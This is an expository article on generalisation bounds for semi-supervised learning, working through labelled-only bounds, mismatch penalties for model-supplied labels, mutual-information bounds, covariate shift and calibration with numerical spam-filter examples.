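# Generalisation bounds for semi-supervised learning: what unlabelled data can guarantee and what it costs

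## Risk, labelled and unlabelled samples, and what a generalisation bound says

Semi-supervised learning trains a predictor on a small sample of labelled examples and a usually much larger sample of unlabelled ones. A label is the output the predictor should give, such as "spam" for an email or a diagnosis for an X-ray. Labelling usually takes an expert's time, whereas emails and X-rays accumulate anyway, so researchers have long hoped that unlabelled examples could replace some of the expert's work. Self-training, in which a classifier labels new examples and then learns from those labels, dates from the 1960s. Mey and Loog (2022), in *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, survey the theory and warn that unlabelled data can make a predictor worse when the data do not satisfy the method's assumptions.

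A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a predictor's error on new data in terms of its error on the training data. Such bounds are standard for labelled examples, but unlabelled examples complicate them because their labels are missing. If a model fills in those labels, the bound gains a mismatch penalty, which grows with the distance between the true distribution and the one the model represents. To judge whether the extra data were worth that penalty, a reader needs to compare the bound with the one for labelled data alone.

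### The setting

Let $P(X,Y)$ be the unknown joint distribution of inputs and labels. The learner (the training algorithm) receives $n$ labelled pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ from $P(X,Y)$ and $m$ further inputs $x_{n+1},\dots,x_{n+m}$ from $P(X)$, the marginal distribution of inputs. All draws are independent. Semi-supervised learning uses both samples, while labelled-only learning uses only the $n$ pairs.

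The learner picks a predictor $h$ from a hypothesis class $H$, a set of candidate rules such as all straight-line boundaries in a plane. A loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ scores each prediction. In classification it is usually the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected loss on a new example:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)].$$

Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the labelled sample:

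$$\hat R(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

The generalisation gap is $R(h)-\hat R(h)$. Excess risk is the risk minus the lowest attainable risk, which is ambiguous unless the writer states whether the minimum is over the hypothesis class or over all predictors. Suppose a classifier errs on 8% of its training examples and 13% of new ones, while the best rule in its class would err on 10% of new examples and the best possible rule on 6%. Then the generalisation gap is 5 percentage points, the excess risk within the class is 3 points, and the excess risk over all predictors is 7 points.

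All of this assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training sample. The theory does not cover a language model that is trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then applied to tweets. In semi-supervised learning, the unlabelled inputs must also come from that distribution, so the setting above does not describe data in which the labelled patients come from one hospital and the unlabelled patients from another.

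### The labelled-only bound

The definition of a generalisation bound in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires the bound to hold for every distribution, every sample size and every confidence level $1-\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample.

Start with a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. Its losses on the labelled examples are $n$ independent numbers with mean $R(h)$, and Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far their average can fall below that mean:

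$$\Pr\big(R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A learner, however, chooses $h$ after seeing the data, so the argument no longer applies. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives an extreme example. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the sample contains $n$ of them, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to IDs. Some hypothesis fits the sample perfectly, so its empirical risk is zero. But at least half of the students are outside the sample, and for them its predictions are no better than chance, so its expected risk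 is at least 1/4. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about practice, noting that the one-hypothesis formula is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample is used to fit and evaluate a classifier.

The standard repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $k$ hypotheses, allow each one a failure probability of $\delta/k$. The total stays at $\delta$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis in the class satisfies

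$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality holds for all $k$ hypotheses at once, so it holds for whichever one the learner chooses. The bound depends on $k$ only through $\ln k$, which is why it can still be useful for large classes.

With $k=1{,}000$, $n=500$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\ln(k/\delta)=\ln 20{,}000\approx 9.90$ and the square root is about 0.100. A classifier with 8% training error therefore has a risk of at most about 18%, at 95% confidence. For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, the allowance would be 0.055. Halving the allowance takes four times as many labels. In the birthday example, $k=2^{2n}$, so the allowance is at least $\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx0.83$ whatever the sample size, which makes the bound valid but too loose to be useful.

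The 95% refers to the random draw of the sample, because a given hypothesis has a fixed risk and only its empirical risk varies from sample to sample. As Seldin stresses, the theorem limits how often a hypothesis will look much better on a sample than it is, and we cannot tell from the data whether our sample is one of the misleading ones.

A bound on the gap also yields a bound on the excess risk within the class. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the two-sided version, in which $|R(h)-\hat R(h)|\le\varepsilon$ for all $h$ with $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2k/\delta)/(2n)}$. Let $\hat h$ minimise the empirical risk and let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis in the class. Then

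$$R(\hat h)\le\hat R(\hat h)+\varepsilon\le\hat R(h^*)+\varepsilon\le R(h^*)+2\varepsilon.$$

With the numbers above, the chosen classifier is at most about 21 percentage points worse than the best one available.

So far nothing has required that any hypothesis in the class be right. Theorists call this the agnostic case, and the aim there is to come close to the best member of the class. In the realisable case some hypothesis has zero risk, and the arithmetic improves. A hypothesis with risk above $\varepsilon$ gets through $n$ labelled examples without a mistake with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis that fits the sample perfectly has

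$$R(h)\le\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n}.$$

For the same $k$, $n$ and $\delta$, this gives 0.02 instead of 0.10. The gap between $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ is so large that comparing a semi-supervised bound from one case with a labelled-only bound from the other is worthless.

Most classes in use are infinite, which makes $\ln k$ infinite too. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) avoided this problem by counting labellings instead of hypotheses, since many hypotheses label a finite sample identically. The VC dimension $d$ of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three suitably placed points, but never all sixteen labellings of four, so $d=3$. The VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of rules that take the sign of $\sin(ax)$, a class with one parameter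 but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of well-chosen points.

Once the sample is larger than $d$, the number of distinct labellings grows only like a power of $n$, and the logarithm of that number takes the place of $\ln k$. In Seldin's version, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all $h$ in the class,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln\!\big(2((2n)^{d}+1)/\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

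For lines in the plane with $n=500$ and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance is 0.62, and reducing it to 0.10 would take roughly 29,000 labelled points. That is more than anyone needs to fit a line, because the formula has to cover the worst distribution and every line at once. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* therefore treats a bound of this type as intentionally conservative in small samples. For neural networks with more parameters than training examples, bounds that count parameters in this way usually exceed 1 and so rule out no error rate.

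### What an unlabelled input lacks

Any joint distribution factors into the input distribution and the label distribution, $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and the risk splits in the same way:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P(X)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P(Y\mid X)}\,\ell(h(X),Y)\Big].$$

An unlabelled input is a sample for the outer average over inputs, but not for the inner average over labels. The loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ cannot be computed without $y$, so we cannot simply add the $m$ unlabelled inputs to the $n$ labelled pairs in the empirical risk.

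A model can supply the missing label. It may assign each input a single label (a pseudo-label) or give each possible label a probability $q(y\mid x)$, in which case the learner averages the loss over the labels, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose emails with certain features are spam with probability 0.9, the model estimates that probability as 0.6, and the classifier labels them spam. The true expected loss is 0.1, but the estimate based on the model is 0.4. More unlabelled emails of this kind will not correct this error, because the model gives them all the same wrong probability. They make the estimate of the loss under $P(X)\,q(Y\mid X)$ more precise, but the user needs the loss under the true distribution.

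Unlabelled inputs alone can also constrain the choice of hypothesis. Mey and Loog describe a method based on the disagreement between two hypotheses, $d(f,g)=\Pr(f(X)\ne g(X))$, which the learner can estimate without labels by counting how often their predictions differ. If two spam filters give different answers on 300 of 10,000 unlabelled emails, their disagreement is about 0.03. Their risks under the 0–1 loss can differ by at most that amount, though the count doesn't show which filter is better.

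The learner can also use the unlabelled sample to shrink the class. Suppose it removes 950 of the 1,000 hypotheses after looking only at the $m$ unlabelled inputs. Those inputs are independent of the labelled pairs, so the union bound has to cover only the remaining 50 hypotheses, and the allowance falls from 0.100 to 0.083. The bound is valid even if the reason for removing hypotheses is poor, but a poor reason may remove the ones with low risk. To believe that the low-risk hypotheses remain, one needs a link assumption, which says that the input distribution carries information about the labels. Rigollet's *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* makes the usefulness of unlabelled data depend on such an assumption.

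Mey and Loog point out that the risk itself depends on $P(X)$, so $P(X)$ can be relevant even when it carries no information about $P(Y\mid X)$. If a filter is wrong on all short emails and right on all others, its risk is the share of short emails, and unlabelled emails are enough to estimate that share.

### Divergences, mutual information and sub-Gaussian losses

Semi-supervised bounds need a measure of how far a model's distribution lies from the true one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (1951) of $P$ from $Q$ is

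$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. For the email above, with true probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and modelled ones (0.6, 0.4), it is $0.9\ln1.5+0.1\ln0.25\approx0.23$. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.31, so the order matters. It matters most when the model gives probability zero to something that can happen, since the divergence is then infinite.

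Total variation distance is tamer. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) defines it as half the total absolute difference,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z|P(z)-Q(z)|,$$

again with an integral for continuous variables. For the email it is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3)=0.3$, and it never exceeds 1. Its attraction is a direct link to risk: for a loss with a bounded range, the expected losses under $P$ and under $Q$ differ by at most that range times the total variation distance. The email attains this limit exactly, since the two expected losses were 0.1 and 0.4. Pinsker's inequality, from the 1960s, connects the two measures through $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which here gives 0.34 as a limit on the true 0.3.

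Mutual information measures the dependence between two variables. In the standard definition, which *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) also uses, $I(A;B)$ is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of $A$ and $B$ from the product of their marginal distributions. If it rains on half of all days and someone carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, the mutual information between rain and umbrella is $\ln2\approx0.69$. If they decide by coin toss instead, it is zero. Learning theorists usually measure it between the training sample and the learned hypothesis. It is at most $\ln k$ for a learner that chooses among $k$ hypotheses, and far lower for one whose choice barely depends on the data, so bounds based on mutual information can be tighter than bounds based on the number of hypotheses.

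The last definition relaxes the requirement that the loss lie between 0 and 1. A random variable $Z$ is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian if

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(Z-\mathbb{E}Z)}\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every real }\lambda,$$

which means, roughly, that large deviations are no more common than for a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any variable confined to an interval $[a,b]$ qualifies with $\sigma=(b-a)/2$, as *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) notes, so the 0–1 loss has $\sigma=1/2$. Averaging $n$ independent losses reduces the parameter to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, a step that *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) uses in its proofs; for 500 examples and the 0–1 loss that is about 0.022. Hoeffding's inequality for bounded losses follows from these two facts. The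 condition does exclude some common cases. The squared error of a regression with normally distributed noise is not sub-Gaussian, because squaring makes the tail too heavy.

### Three questions about a claimed gain

Papers on semi-supervised learning often claim that unlabelled data "improve generalisation". This can mean at least three things, and proving one does not prove the others.

The claim that unlabelled data helps may mean that an upper bound on the risk falls. Suppose a labelled-only classifier has a bound of 0.62 and a true risk of 0.05, and a new semi-supervised method has a bound of 0.40 and a true risk of 0.20. Both bounds hold, but the new method's true risk is four times as high. The smaller upper bound is still useful to a user who needs a certificate and has no other, but it isn't evidence that predictions improved.

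Or it may mean that a particular algorithm has lower risk when it receives the $m$ inputs as well as the $n$ pairs. Proving this requires either an exact calculation of both risks or an upper bound on the semi-supervised risk that lies below a lower bound on the labelled-only risk. An experiment with held-out labels can estimate the difference directly. Either way, the conclusion is shown only for the two algorithms compared, on that kind of data, and it is easy to reach when the labelled-only baseline is weak.

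The most ambitious reading concerns the best possible learner. Here the yardstick is the minimax excess risk,

$$\inf_{A}\,\sup_{P}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R\big(A(S_n,U_m)\big)-\inf_{h\in H}R(h)\Big],$$

where $A$ ranges over all learners, $P$ over the distributions that the problem allows, and $S_n$ and $U_m$ are the labelled and unlabelled samples. The minimax rate is the speed at which this quantity falls as the samples grow. An equivalent habit is to count the labelled examples that the best learner needs in the worst case. Mey and Loog report a conjecture of this type by Ben-David and colleagues (2008): without assumptions about how labels relate to inputs, unlabelled data reduce that number by at most a constant factor that depends only on the hypothesis class. As the survey also observes, such comparisons are worst-case by construction, and a friendlier target may permit a larger gain. So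 a theorem that unlabelled data cannot help the best learner in the worst case does not contradict an experiment in which they helped.

### Labelling only the given inputs

The setting so far is inductive, meaning that the predictor has to work on inputs nobody has seen yet. Some tasks require predictions only for a given set of inputs. For example, if a historian has already dated 500 of an archive's 10,000 scanned letters, the archivists may want dates only for the other 9,500. This is the transductive setting, which Vladimir Vapnik introduced in the 1970s. The target is now the average loss on the $m$ given inputs, whose labels exist but remain hidden, rather than the risk.

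The source of randomness changes too. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications* (2023) treats the whole collection as fixed and lets chance enter only through the random selection of the training examples from it. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for sampling without replacement, so the labelled-only argument carries over with little change. For $k$ hypotheses and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss on the unlabelled items exceeds the average on the labelled ones by at most

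$$\Big(1+\frac nm\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the archive, with $k=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 0.105.

The formula applies only if the historian picked the 500 letters at random, and not, for example, because they were the most legible. The $k$ hypotheses may depend on all 10,000 scans, as long as they do not depend on which letters have dates or on what the dates are. Because the hypotheses may depend on the scans, the 0.105 does not cover letters from a collection the archive buys later, although the trained predictor will still produce dates for them.

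## Bounding the risk when a model supplies the missing labels

The error from a model's wrong label probabilities does not shrink as unlabelled examples accumulate, so a valid bound must include it as a separate term. Separating this error from sampling error takes one line of algebra, but bounding its size is harder and causes most of the trouble with these bounds.

### Splitting the gap

Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to label $y$ at input $x$, and let

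$$\ell_q(h,x)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)$$

be the loss averaged over the model's labels. The learner minimises a weighted training loss,

$$\hat R_\beta(h)=\beta\,\hat R(h)+(1-\beta)\,\hat R_q(h),\qquad \hat R_q(h)=\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n+m}\ell_q(h,x_i),$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\beta=1$ gives labelled-only learning, and $\beta=0$ relies on the model entirely. The $n$ labelled inputs appear in both averages, because the model can label them too.

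Aminian, Abroshan and colleagues (2022) analyse this training loss in *An Information-theoretical Approach to Semi-supervised Learning under Covariate-shift*. It includes two common methods as special cases. In pseudo-labelling, the model assigns each input its most probable label. In entropy minimisation, the predictor being trained supplies the label probabilities, and the loss is the log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label). The model-labelled loss is then the entropy of the prediction, so training favours confident predictions.

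Write $R_q(h)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell_q(h,X)$ for the risk under the implied distribution $P(X)\,q(Y\mid X)$. Adding and subtracting $(1-\beta)R_q(h)$ gives

$$R(h)-\hat R_\beta(h)=\beta\big[R(h)-\hat R(h)\big]+(1-\beta)\big[R_q(h)-\hat R_q(h)\big]+(1-\beta)\,\Delta(h),$$

where

$$\Delta(h)=R(h)-R_q(h).$$

This identity holds without any assumptions. The bracketed terms are sampling errors, one from an average over $n$ pairs and the other from an average over $n+m$ inputs, and both shrink as the samples grow. $\Delta(h)$ is a bias. It is a difference between two expectations, so neither $n$ nor $m$ appears in it.

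If the class has $k$ hypotheses and the model was fixed before the samples were drawn, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound can bound both brackets. For $k=1{,}000$, $n=500$, $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, with half of $\delta$ given to each bracket, the allowances are 0.103 for the labelled average and 0.023 for the model-labelled one. With $\beta=1/2$, every hypothesis then has a risk of at most its weighted training loss plus 0.063 plus half of $\Delta(h)$. The model must be fixed in advance because one that has learned from the 500 pairs may fit those inputs unusually well.

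### Limiting the bias by a distance between distributions

At a single input, the true and model-labelled losses differ by $\sum_y\big(P(y\mid x)-q(y\mid x)\big)\ell(h(x),y)$. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. We can subtract 1/2 from every loss without changing the sum, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The shifted losses are at most 1/2 in size, so the difference is at most half the total absolute difference in probability, which is the total variation distance. Averaging over inputs gives

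$$|\Delta(h)|\le\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid X),\,q(\cdot\mid X)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the simplest form of the mismatch penalty. When the model that supplies the labels is separate from the predictor, the penalty doesn't depend on $h$, so it applies to every hypothesis at once.

A version with KL divergence also works for unbounded losses, as long as they are sub-Gaussian. It starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality: for any function $g$ and any number $\lambda$,

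$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_A\,g-\ln\mathbb{E}_B\,e^{\lambda g}\le\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B).$$

If $g$ is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian under $B$, the logarithm is at most $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_B\,g+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. For positive $\lambda$ this gives $\mathbb{E}_A\,g-\mathbb{E}_B\,g\le\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $\lambda$, together with the same argument for $-g$, yields

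$$|\mathbb{E}_A\,g-\mathbb{E}_B\,g|\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)}.$$

Now let $A$ be the model's label distribution at an input, $B$ the true one, and $g$ the loss. An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so

$$|\Delta(h)|\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid X)\big)}.$$

Papers often state the penalty as a divergence between joint distributions, which amounts to the same thing when both sides share $P(X)$. By the chain rule, the logarithm inside the joint divergence is

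$$\ln\frac{P(x)\,q(y\mid x)}{P(x)\,P(y\mid x)}=\ln\frac{q(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x)},$$

so the joint divergence equals the average divergence between label distributions. Total variation behaves in the same way, because $P(x)$ factors out of each absolute difference. A model with its own input distribution $Q(X)$ would add $\mathrm{KL}(Q(X)\,\|\,P(X))$, and it would take the average over labels under $Q(X)$.

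Suppose every email is spam with probability 0.8 and the model estimates this probability as 0.9. The total variation distance is 0.1. The KL divergence of the model from the truth is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)\approx0.037$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so with $\sigma=1/2$ the KL penalty is $\sqrt{0.037/2}\approx0.135$. A filter that labels every email as spam has a true risk of 0.2 and a model-labelled risk of 0.1, so $\Delta=0.1$. This equals the total variation distance, so the total variation bound is tight here, and the KL penalty is about a third larger than $\Delta$.

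These two penalties are Corollaries 3 and 1 of Aminian and colleagues. Corollary 1 states the divergence as KL(model‖truth), but its proof ends with KL(truth‖model), which is 0.044 in the example and gives a penalty of 0.149. Using KL(model‖truth) requires the loss to be sub-Gaussian under the true labels, while using KL(truth‖model) requires it to be sub-Gaussian under the model's labels. A bounded loss satisfies both conditions, so one may use the smaller value. Corollary 3 multiplies the total variation distance by $2L$ for a loss between 0 and $L$, but the shifting argument shows that $L$ is enough, so the published penalty is twice as large as necessary.

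Sugiyama and Uchida (2025) use a different inequality in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, for labels that carry probabilities. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\sqrt{R(h)}-\sqrt{R_q(h)}\big|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X)\big)}.$$

This inequality is tighter than the additive KL bound when risks are small. If the true risk is 0.02 and the model's estimate is 0.01, the divergence is about 0.0039. The inequality then limits the true risk to 0.036, while the additive KL bound limits it to 0.054. In the example with 0.8 and 0.9, the additive KL bound is tighter, with a limit of 0.25 compared with 0.38.

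Their bound for the trained classifier keeps a positive penalty however large $n$ becomes, as any bound of this kind must unless the labels improve. It also contains a term that falls only as $n^{-1/4}$ and has the label divergence in its coefficient. They interpret this term as showing that poor labels slow convergence, but the slow rate seems to come from the square roots in the bound. For the same bounded loss, the additive argument gives the usual $1/\sqrt n$ term plus a constant.

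### Sampling terms with mutual information

Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky replaced the number of hypotheses in the sampling allowance with mutual information in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017). Their result follows from the inequality above. Let $A$ be the joint distribution of the training sample $S_n$ and the learned hypothesis $\hat h$, and let $B$ pair $\hat h$ with a fresh, independent sample. On a fresh sample the average loss has the risk as its expectation, and it is $\sigma/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian. The divergence of $A$ from $B$ is the mutual information by definition, so

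$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(\hat h)-\hat R(\hat h)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(\hat h;S_n)}{n}}.$$

This limits the average gap over repeated draws of the sample, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds for 95% of samples.

Aminian and colleagues apply the inequality to each average in the weighted loss. Their Theorem 1 covers an ideal learner that knows $P(Y\mid X)$ and can average the loss over the true label probabilities. Write $X_{1:n}$ for the labelled inputs and $U_m$ for the unlabelled ones. When both come from the same distribution, the expected gap is at most

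$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(\hat h;S_n)}{n}}+(1-\beta)\left[\frac{n}{n+m}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(\hat h;X_{1:n})}{n}}+\frac{m}{n+m}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(\hat h;U_m)}{m}}\right].$$

(The value of $\sigma$ may differ between the supervised and the averaged loss; for a loss between 0 and 1 it is 1/2 in both.)

Proposition 1 replaces the true label probabilities with the model's and adds $(1-\beta)\,|\Delta|$, where $\Delta$ is now the average of $\Delta(\hat h)$ over the hypotheses that training may produce. The absolute value is necessary because $\Delta$ can be negative, but it appears only in the proof and is missing from the published statement. Under Proposition 1, the model also no longer has to be fixed in advance. If its labels depend on the data only through $\hat h$, as they do in entropy minimisation, the mutual information already accounts for the dependence.

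Corollary 4 turns this into a rate for a class of $k$ hypotheses, where no information term exceeds $\ln k$. The labelled and unlabelled inputs are independent, so the information terms for them add up to at most the information in both together, and one root can replace the two in the bracket:

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln k}{n}}+(1-\beta)\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n+m}}+\epsilon\right),\qquad |\Delta|\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\epsilon.$$

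If $\epsilon$ is negligible and $\beta=n/(n+m)$, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt m$ once $m$ is much larger than $n$. That is the basis for the paper's claim that unlabelled data improve the convergence rate.

The claim depends heavily on $\epsilon$. With 500 labels, 10,000 unlabelled inputs and 1,000 hypotheses, the sampling terms come to 0.021, against 0.083 for labelled-only learning. A bias of 0.1, as in the spam example, adds 0.095. The total is 0.116, already above the labelled-only figure, and unlimited unlabelled data would only bring it down to 0.1. (A full comparison also has to include the training losses, which differ between the two methods.)

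If training is deterministic and the weights are real numbers, the mutual information between the hypothesis and the sample can be infinite. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) notes that the original bound can be vacuous even when the true gap vanishes. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019), Yuheng Bu, Shaofeng Zou and Venugopal Veeravalli instead use the mutual information between $\hat h$ and each training example separately. For example, if the hypothesis is the mean of $n$ normally distributed numbers, its mutual information with the whole sample is infinite, but with any single number it is $\tfrac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$, or about $1/(2n)$. Such refinements tighten the sampling terms but do not change $\Delta$.

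### When the labelled inputs come from elsewhere

Theorem 1 and Proposition 1 also allow covariate shift, in which labelled inputs follow one distribution, $P_L(X)$, while unlabelled and new inputs follow another, $P_U(X)$. The label distribution $P(Y\mid X)$ must be the same for both. The supervised part of the bound becomes

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(\hat h;S_n)}{n}+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_L\,\|\,P_U)},$$

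with the information and the divergence under one root. The term for $X_{1:n}$ changes in the same way, and the term for $U_m$ stays as it was. The extra divergence arises because the fresh sample in the proof now has to come from $P_U$. Each of the $n$ labelled inputs adds one copy of $\mathrm{KL}(P_L\|P_U)$, and dividing by $n$ leaves a full copy that more labels cannot reduce.

If half of the labelled emails are short, but 60% of the unlabelled and future ones are, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the divergence is 0.020 and the term containing its square root is about 0.10 before weighting. In the whole bound, this shift term has weight $\beta+(1-\beta)\frac{n}{n+m}$, the combined weight of the labelled inputs. Lowering $\beta$ therefore reduces the contribution of the shift but raises the weight on the mismatch penalty, so a user has to decide which error is smaller.

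The divergence is infinite if some kind of labelled input never occurs among the unlabelled ones. To avoid this, Corollary 2 replaces the divergence with a total variation distance, which is outside the root and never exceeds 1.

Aminian and colleagues test a method based on these results on the MNIST handwritten digits. They draw 90% of the labelled images from the digits 0–4 and 90% of the unlabelled ones from 5–9. Selecting examples by label usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$, so the shift assumption holds only if each image shows one unambiguous digit. In that case $\mathrm{KL}(P_L\|P_U)$ is at least 1.76 nats, and the supervised part of the bound is at least $0.94\beta$. The 0–1 loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\beta$ is small.

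Their experiment with artificial data used 300 labelled points, 3,000 unlabelled points and $\beta=0.02$. In runs where the test inputs had shifted a little further than the unlabelled ones, labelled-only training reached 76.1% accuracy, entropy minimisation 87.4% (standard deviation 3.2 points) and the new method 87.6% (standard deviation 7.0 points). Unlabelled data clearly helped, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer the new method to entropy minimisation.

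### How well the penalty tracks the harm

Unambiguous labels can also make the KL penalty infinite, because neural network classifiers usually give every label some probability. If an image is certainly a 7 and the model gives 1% probability to other digits, KL(model‖truth) is infinite, although the total variation distance is only 0.01. Corollary 1 as stated therefore gives no useful bound for MNIST. KL(truth‖model) is only 0.010 for that image, and for a bounded loss it gives a penalty of 0.07. It is infinite when the model gives probability zero to a label that can occur.

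A practical advantage of KL(truth‖model) is that labelled data can be used to bound it from above. It equals the model's expected log-loss minus the entropy of the true labels. That entropy is never negative, so the log-loss on held-out labels estimates an upper bound on the divergence. The bound can be loose. In the spam example, the log-loss is 0.54 and the divergence is 0.044, so a user who knew only the log-loss would compute a penalty of 0.52 instead of 0.149.

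If the model assigns each input a single label (a hard pseudo-label), the total variation distance at that input is the probability that the label is wrong, so the average penalty is the pseudo-label error rate. Similarly, for tasks where an input can have several labels at once, *From Ambiguity to Action* (2026) proves that the true and pseudo-label risks differ by at most a constant times the expected Hamming distance, which is the number of labels that differ.

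Even the best possible hard pseudo-labels therefore incur a penalty equal to the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. If every email is spam with probability 0.8, labelling them all "spam" incurs a penalty of 0.2. The penalty was only 0.1 for the model with soft probabilities of 0.9, and it would be zero for soft probabilities of 0.8.

Yet those hard labels lead to the right choice of classifier. Suppose a filter disagrees with them on a fraction $a$ of the emails. Its pseudo-label risk is $a$ and its true risk is $0.2+0.6a$, so ranking the filters by either risk gives the same order. The penalty is large because pseudo-labels hide the unavoidable errors, but hiding them does not change this order.

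The algebra for excess risk makes this precise. Let $\hat h$ minimise $\hat R_\beta$, let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis in the class, and let $\varepsilon$ limit the combined sampling error for every hypothesis. Then

$$R(\hat h)-R(h^*)\le2\varepsilon+(1-\beta)\big[\Delta(\hat h)-\Delta(h^*)\big].$$

The size of $\Delta$ matters for an upper bound on the risk, but only its variation across hypotheses matters for choosing a classifier, because a constant added to $\Delta$ for all hypotheses cancels when comparing them. A divergence does not separate the size of $\Delta$ from this variation.

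Entropy minimisation shows how the variation can do harm. If the true spam probability is 0.8, a predictor that always gives 0.9 has a log-loss of 0.33 under its own labels and 0.54 under the true ones. For a predictor that always gives 0.99, the losses are 0.06 and 0.93 respectively. The model-labelled loss is lower for the more overconfident predictor, so the labelled part of the training loss has to keep training from selecting it.

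A model is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives probability $s$, a fraction $s$ has the label. Aminian and colleagues remark that poor calibration loosens their bound, but good calibration doesn't guarantee a small penalty. Suppose half of all emails have a spam probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. A model that gives 0.5 to every email is perfectly calibrated, but its total variation distance from the true probabilities is 0.45.

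Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) separate the two kinds of error in *Beyond calibration*. Let $C$ be the true label distribution averaged over all inputs that receive the same score. For the log-loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q\big)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,q)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,C\big).$$

The calibration loss is the divergence of $q$ from $C$, and the grouping loss is the divergence of $C$ from the truth. The base-rate model has a calibration loss of zero and a grouping loss of 0.49 nats. Recalibration does not change the grouping loss, because it adjusts the scores without separating inputs that share a score.

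They estimated a lower limit on the grouping loss of 15 image classifiers. On a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, this limit was substantial for most of the classifiers, even after recalibration. On ordinary photographs like those in the training data, they found little or no grouping loss. That is somewhat reassuring when there is no covariate shift, though the actual loss could be larger than the estimated limit.

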